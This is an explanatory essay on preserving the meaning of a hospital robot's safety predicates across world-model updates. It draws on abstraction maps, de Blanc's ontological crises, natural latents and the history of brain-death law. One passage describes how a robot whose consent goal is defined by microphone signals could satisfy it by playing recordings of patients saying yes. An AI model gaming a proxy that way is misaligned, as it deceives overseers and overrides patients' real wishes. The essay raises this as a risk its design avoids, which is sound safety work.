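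During an appeal, the robot follows the stricter reading of each disputed word, and a nurse takes over any care that this prevents the robot from giving. This takes up staff time, so a second appeal against the same entry must raise a case that the panel hasn't considered. The patient whom the robot exposed to visitors has such a case, because the entry for harm lists embarrassment as a known gap. The panel can decide to count embarrassment as harm, and the engineers must then find a variable for it.

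## Keeping the mapping stable when the world model changes

When the engineers find a variable for embarrassment, they will have to add it to the world model, which every other entry in the dictionary depends on. The model will also change for other reasons, such as when a supplier fits a new sensor or replaces hand-written physics with a trained network. Somebody then has to work out what "person", "harm" and "consent" refer to in states that nobody could describe when the panel defined those words.

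How hard it is to keep the mapping stable depends on how the model changes. Engineers may split a variable, as when a yes-or-no flag for contact becomes a force in newtons. They may add a variable for something the old model left out, such as what patients say aloud. Or they may replace all the variables, leaving no obvious counterparts for the old ones. Splitting and adding are much easier to handle, because engineers can still work out the old state from the new one.

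### Abstraction maps and inherited predicates

Let S be the old set of states and S′ the new one. An abstraction map α sends each new state to the old state that matches it. After a split, α calculates the old value from the new ones, for example by setting the contact flag to "yes" whenever the force exceeds 0.5 newtons. After an addition, it simply drops the new variable. Every old predicate P then has an inherited version on the new states:

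P′(s′) := P(α(s′))

In words, the inherited predicate is true of a detailed state exactly when the old predicate was true of its coarse counterpart.

This preserves every old verdict, and therefore the logical relations between predicates. It also preserves proofs if, whenever an action can lead from s′ to t′ in the new model, the same action can lead from α(s′) to α(t′) in the old one. Applying α to each state then turns any sequence of events in the new model into a sequence that the old model allows. If the old proof showed that Harm is false throughout every such sequence, the inherited Harm is false throughout every sequence in the new model too. The verifier doesn't need to run again, provided the robot still chooses its actions as it did before.

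Dalrymple and colleagues call a coarse model a sound abstraction if it allows for everything the detailed model can do in one step. This condition can easily fail. For example, if the old model assumed that contact ends when the robot's motor stops, and the new one includes a jammed gripper that keeps squeezing, the old proof no longer applies.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5, where Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Physics has no variable for harm, so even that proof, though it would support the model's predictions, would not show that anyone had grounded "harm" correctly.

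Their definition also lets one detailed state match several coarse ones, which is useful when the old sensor was erratic. If the contact switch sometimes closed at 0.3 newtons and sometimes only at 0.7, a force of 0.5 newtons matches both "contact" and "no contact". The engineers can treat the old predicate as certainly true if it holds in every matching coarse state, and as possibly true if it holds in at least one.

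### Slow crushing

Suppose the supplier first verified the robot in a cruder world model than the hospital's, with only a contact flag and the speed of the arm. Its engineers defined harm as contact at more than 0.25 metres a second. The new model adds the force and the region of the body. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| What happens | Old state | Inherited Harm | Injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
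| The arm strikes a cheek at 0.6 m/s with 90 newtons | Contact, fast | True | Yes |
| The arm brushes a sleeve at 0.4 m/s with 2 newtons | Contact, fast | True | No |
| The arm rests on a shoulder at 0.05 m/s with 5 newtons | Contact, slow | False | No |
| The arm presses a hand against the bed rail at 0.05 m/s with 300 newtons | Contact, slow | False | Yes |

The crushed hand and the gentle touch on the shoulder have the same state in the old model, so no formula in the old variables can distinguish them. The inherited predicate is false of both. It reproduces all the supplier's verdicts but still allows the robot to break a patient's fingers if it moves slowly.

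The supplier presumably never meant to permit that. Its engineers used speed because the model had no variable for force, and the accidents they imagined involved fast-moving arms. Keeping the old verdicts gave the same results as keeping the old purpose until the new variable allowed the model to distinguish the two.

Engineers can find such cases automatically. They propose a new predicate Q, such as the force limits in Overload, and use a solver to search for two detailed states with the same coarse counterpart but different values of Q. If no such pair exists, the old model could already express Q. Here the solver would find two pairs, the shoulder with the crushed hand and the cheek with the sleeve.

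The old verdicts may still be worth keeping. Staff have learned to work around them, the hospital may have approved the robot because of them, and an engineer who can revise a predicate "in the spirit of" the original can also revise it to suit the robot. One compromise is to define the new harm as the inherited Harm or Overload. Everything that counted as harm still does, and crushing now counts too, so the ban only gets stricter. The drawback is that brushing a sleeve too quickly remains a violation, and the engineers shouldn't remove it on their own authority because that would loosen the rule.

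### A patient who contradicts her record

Now suppose an early version of the model represented consent only by the entry in a patient's record, and the hospital later fits the robot with a microphone. The new model has a variable for speech, which α drops. If two patients' records both show a yes, but one patient is telling the robot not to touch her while the other lies quietly, α maps both cases to the same old state. The inherited Consent is therefore true of both patients, and lifting either of them would pass verification.

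An added variable can contradict the old ones because it is separate from them. Splitting a variable can't create this kind of conflict, because the old value is a function of the new ones.

The dictionary already covers this case. It designates Withdraw as the patient saying or signalling that she takes back a permission, and treats the record as a copy that may be wrong. Because the designation refers to the patient rather than to any variable, it still applies when a microphone is added. The engineers have to rewrite a formula, but nobody has to reconsider what consent is. If the entry had only defined Consent as a yes in the record, nobody could tell from it whether the hospital cared about what the patient says or about the record itself.

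The microphone also picks up sounds that the designation doesn't cover. The ward panel decided that a patient can agree in advance to being turned in her sleep. It didn't decide whether she withdraws that agreement if she mumbles "no" while asleep. Nobody had asked, because the model couldn't represent the mumbling before the hospital fitted the microphone.

### Choosing a map when everything changes

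If the supplier replaces the whole model with a trained network whose state is a list of several hundred numbers, nobody can write α by hand. Peter de Blanc discussed an abstract version of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain them. In his example, an agent whose model is based on classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. Its new model is quantum mechanical and may not refer to atoms at all.

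Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't change when the model does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what happens in the world, and a reading is a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. If Consent were defined as a pattern of microphone signals, a robot on the ward might achieve its goal by playing recordings of patients saying yes.

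He proposes to compute the map instead. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The map φ turns a new state into probabilities over old states, and a second map, φ⁻¹, goes the other way, though it need not be a true inverse. A program chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. It minimises

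Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match. (The paper's printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term; this version follows its description in words.)

The expression φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ translates a state of the new model into the old model, applies the old model's prediction for action x, and translates the result back. The first sum is small if this result is close to the new model's own prediction. The second checks the same thing starting from the old model, and the other two terms require the models to predict the same sensor readings.

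De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map was:

| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probabilities of about one half each |
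| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent's goal therefore carries over to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. A goal that referred to old cell 2 would have translated less clearly, because the middle of the new corridor would satisfy it with a probability of about 0.5. This translation can turn a predicate that used to be plainly true or false into a probability, and someone then has to set a threshold again.

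De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. It works only for finite models, assumes the sensors and actions stay the same, and uses a search that can get stuck on inferior maps. The hospital's microphone would break the assumption about sensors.

A deeper weakness is that the map depends only on the structure of the two models. De Blanc wanted this, so that the names of states make no difference. But suppose the old model distinguished patients who want a lift from patients who would rather not but are too polite to object, and both groups behave identically in every way that the model tracks. Exchanging the two groups leaves every term in the formula unchanged, so a map that mistakes the unwilling patients for the willing ones gets the same score as the correct map, and the program could return either.

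Hibbard, who suggested that humans could vote on who is human, had earlier proposed an alternative in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). Designers give the agent specifications of the things they care about, and the agent looks for matching structures in its learned model. The specifications may include text, images and sounds. For a person, that might be a name and address, a physical description and some recordings. Such a specification is close to a designation written for a machine. Hibbard admits that it may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. On a ward, that would be one of the better outcomes, because staff would notice a robot that couldn't find any people. It would be harder for them to notice that a description had matched the training mannequins.

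### Natural latents

Both proposals assume that the new model contains something for the old word to refer to. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, raises the underlying question of whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that can be translated into one another, or whether one model could divide up the world in a way the other can't express.

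Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a partial answer. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same environment. Both models give the same probabilities for two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with its own latent variable, meaning a quantity that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. Two conditions matter:

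- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. By the theorem, when Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is also redundant, and therefore a natural latent.

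Mediation means that all the information X₁ and X₂ share passes through Bob's latent variable. If Alice can work out Λ from either observation alone, then Λ is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ mediates between itself and X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover that choice, so Λ must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ too.

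Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated chunks gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy approximately holds. Once you know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no information about the motion in the other, so mediation also approximately holds. This largely solves the problem for de Blanc's classical agent. If its designers had defined temperature as the quantity on which separate parts of the gas agree, rather than through the movement of atoms, any successor theory that predicts the same measurements and explains how they are related would have to contain temperature in some form.

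The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately, with the error measured in bits of remaining uncertainty. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats the process. The two results nearly always agree, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines her result to within about 0.12 bits.

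Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. An average like this can be good enough for temperature but dangerous in a safety rule. A predicate that translates perfectly except in one state in a thousand, where it becomes a coin toss, has an average error of only 0.001 bits, but those states could be the ones in which the robot is holding somebody above the floor.

The premise that Alice and Bob agree on X₁ and X₂ is strong. They may disagree about other observations, but the hospital often changes its model because the old one predicted something wrongly. If it adopted the new model to predict bruises better, bruises can't be one of the chosen observations. De Blanc's corridor doesn't satisfy the premise either, because an agent starting from the left end expects to see the right end after three moves in one model and four in the other.

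### Do "person", "harm" and "consent" qualify?

Half of the theorem is enough to carry a word into a new model. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that mediates between two observations determines anything that each observation reveals on its own. So if the new model explains how two observations are connected, the hospital only has to check redundancy. To do this, it can imagine two witnesses with separate evidence and ask whether each could tell, without the other, that the word applies.

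The mapping for "person" is fairly stable. If one witness sees a patient's face at noon and another hears her voice at three, both know that a living human being is in the bed. A model that explains why the face and the voice go together probably contains something that corresponds to her. But a witness with only a camera can't identify a patient under a blanket or rule out a realistic mannequin, so the guarantee of finding something that corresponds to a person is weakest where detectors are already unreliable.

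"Harm" can mean physical injury, or it can mean being worse off than one would otherwise have been. The mapping for physical injury should stay stable through most changes of model because several kinds of evidence bear on it. A broken hip, for example, affects the patient's X-ray, how she walks and what she says about it. The comparative sense is harder to keep stable. Some of the patients killed by a risky treatment would have lived without it, but examining the bodies can't show which ones. The old and new models could therefore predict exactly the same deaths and still give different counts of the patients harmed by the treatment.

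Of the three words, "consent" has the weakest evidence behind it. If a patient says yes with only one nurse in the room, that nurse is the only witness. The record is a second source of evidence, but only if the nurse remembers to make the entry, and a patient's unspoken willingness leaves no evidence. The hospital can create more evidence, as it does when it requires a patient to confirm her agreement to the robot before a lift. Copying the record into a second database wouldn't help, because both copies would contain the same error if the clerk had typed the entry for the wrong patient.

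The mathematics helps most with the most basic words, such as "contact" and "injury". It gives no guarantee for the parts of "harm" and "consent" that people argue about, and those need to stay in designations that people can read and reapply.

### How ventilators split the definition of death

The dictionary defines a person as a living human being, so its entry for Person depends on a definition of "living". American lawyers and doctors had to refine that definition in the twentieth century, because mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped functioning. Until then, the variables for heartbeat and brain function had always changed together.

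Under the common law, a person was dead when all vital functions had ceased, which doctors recognised by the absence of spontaneous breathing and heartbeat. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, explains that nobody needed more detail because the brain soon died without blood, and the heart and lungs soon stopped without the brain. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after she had lost all brain function.

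Under the older definition of death, such a patient was clearly alive. According to the *Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981), that definition required all vital functions to have ceased, "whether or not artificially maintained".

In 1968 a committee at Harvard argued that doctors should treat irreversible coma as death. Clinton reports that its main reasons were practical, namely the burden on patients and families and the cost to the health system. Transplant surgeons had another reason, because organs last better if a machine keeps blood flowing until they are removed. That May, surgeons in Virginia took the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain haemorrhage, without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, on the ground that the state of his brain meant he was already dead. The surgeons had acted on the new grounding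 of "death" before any American legislature adopted it. Kansas was the first state to adopt it, in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme.

Other states followed with differing laws. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model legislation, therefore approved the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980) and published it the following year. Under the Act, a person is dead after either of two events:

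1. "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions"
2. "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem"

The first part keeps the old standard, which the drafters expected to keep deciding the overwhelming majority of cases. The second covers patients on ventilators and reverses how the old standard classified them. The Act also leaves the tests to the medical profession, much as the hospital separates what a word covers from how to measure it. Clinton counts 37 states where the Act is now law.

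Soon after the Uniform Determination of Death Act appeared, Bernat and his colleagues argued in print that it should have had one standard, the loss of all brain functions, with two ways of testing for it depending on whether a machine was supporting the patient's breathing (Bernat, 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). The drafters instead gave two standards without explaining how they were related. According to Clinton, they did so deliberately, to avoid philosophical disputes that might have lost them support. That was a sensible way to get a law passed, but it left later readers with no stated purpose to consult when problems arose with the two halves of the definition.

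### The hypothalamus

The strain arose because patients could meet the clinical tests for brain death without meeting the legal standard, which requires that all functions of the entire brain have ceased. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps to control how much water the body retains. Bernat cites studies in which up to half of the patients who met the American Academy of Neurology's criteria for brain death still had enough hypothalamic function to prevent a disorder that causes severe water loss. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports a similar argument by the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope about the well-known case of Jahi McMath. Pope contends that her doctors followed the clinical standards correctly, and that those standards were insufficient to establish what the law requires.

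The Academy considers this remaining function inconsequential. Other neurologists and bioethicists told Michigan Public (2024) that patients who are correctly declared brain dead won't wake up, even if the hypothalamus is still active. The neurologist Alan Shewmon disagreed, citing a girl who went through puberty after doctors had declared her dead.

The two sides agree about most of the physical facts but disagree about whether "all functions" should mean every function or only those that matter, and better brain scans won't settle that. The commissioners who began revising the Act thought the law should generally change to fit accepted medical practice. Critics could reply that this lets whoever designs the test rewrite the definition.

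"Irreversible" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody could restart the heart, or that the heart won't restart on its own and nobody will try to restart it. Bernat calls the second condition "permanent". The difference matters when surgeons recover organs soon after a donor's heart stops. Alexander Capron, who directed the staff of the presidential commission that endorsed the Act, told Bernat that its members had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent". Nobody had presented them with a case in which the two differed.

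One way to close the gap was to require stricter tests, such as a scan showing that no blood reaches the brain, but that would have reduced the number of organ donors. Another was to loosen the legal standard. *Uniform Determination of Death Act (20__)* (2023), a discussion draft from the same body, now called the Uniform Law Commission, included one option that kept the old wording and another that required permanent coma, the loss of spontaneous breathing and the loss of brainstem reflexes. The second option would have made the hypothalamus irrelevant.

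The commissioners couldn't agree and paused the work in 2023. The Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* page lists the project as "not currently active". *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, attributes the deadlock to the discovery that a body can survive for years after brain death. The original Act was based on evidence that the brain coordinates the body's functions, so that the rest of the body soon fails without it.

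Without a new model law, states are adopting different rules. According to *Dead Donor Rule* (2026), Nevada, New York, New Jersey and a few others specifically require the Academy's guidelines, and advocates in Kansas want the same. A 2026 bill before the Kentucky General Assembly still uses nearly the same wording as in 1980.

### A procedure for updates

The hospital can't wait for the states to agree before it updates its robot. It can, however, make sure that no update changes what a word covers without somebody deciding that it should. The engineers follow these steps, which are invented like the rest of the example:

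1. Give every version of the dictionary a number, and store it with the world model it refers to and the abstraction map from that model to the previous one.
2. Check whether the old model is a sound abstraction of the new one. If it is, keep the old proofs for the inherited predicates. If it isn't, or if the robot's policy has changed, run the verifier again.
3. Rerun the stored distinguishing cases, which the hospital kept as short stories together with people's answers. Rewrite each story in the new variables and see whether the verdict has changed.
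4. Search for pairs of new states that share an old state but get different verdicts from the proposed predicate, and add them to the store.
5. Accept the new entry if no verdict has changed. Otherwise send the changed cases to whoever holds the decision: the panel for coverage, the clinicians for variables and the board for thresholds.

The stories are the most durable part of the mapping. After the world model is completely replaced, the old formulas may no longer mean anything, but "you told a nurse that the robot may lift you, and she forgot to enter it" is as clear as before. The engineers can set up that scene in the new model and check how the new predicate classifies it. They should always compare the result with the answers people originally gave, not just with the previous version's result. Otherwise, ten updates could each shift the boundary by an amount small enough to be mistaken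 for rounding error, and together move it a long way.

Here is what the hospital might find after adding force, speech and hormone levels to the model:

| Stored or new case | Old verdict | New verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse stands in a well-lit corridor | Person | Person | Accepted |
| The arm slowly crushes a hand against the bed rail | No harm | Harm | Clinicians approve the force variable, and the board sets the limit |
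| The record shows a yes, but the patient says "stop" | Consent | No consent | The panel confirms that the designation of Withdraw already covers this |
| A patient agreed to being turned at night, then mumbles "no" in her sleep | Consent | Unclear | The panel decides |
| Doctors have declared a patient on a ventilator brain dead, but her hypothalamus still works | Not a person | Unclear | The panel may keep her under the rule's protection |

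A clean result depends on which stories are in the store. If nobody has written a story about a sleeping patient who mumbles, and the search doesn't return one, the update will pass with that case undecided.

A learned model may change every night without anyone announcing a new version. Delgrange describes the abstraction in such a system as a contract between the model and the environment that needs continuous maintenance, and proposes certificates that the system updates as it collects data. Existing measures of how far the model has diverged from the environment compare transition probabilities and rewards. They could show that the model has begun to mispredict how patients move, but not necessarily that it has stopped distinguishing patients who agreed to a lift from patients who didn't. The hospital can freeze the model between releases, or rerun the stored cases every morning before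 the robot leaves its charging station.

While the panel reviews a case, the robot follows the stricter reading, as it does during an appeal. If the sleeping patient mumbles "no", the robot leaves her where she is and calls a nurse to turn her.
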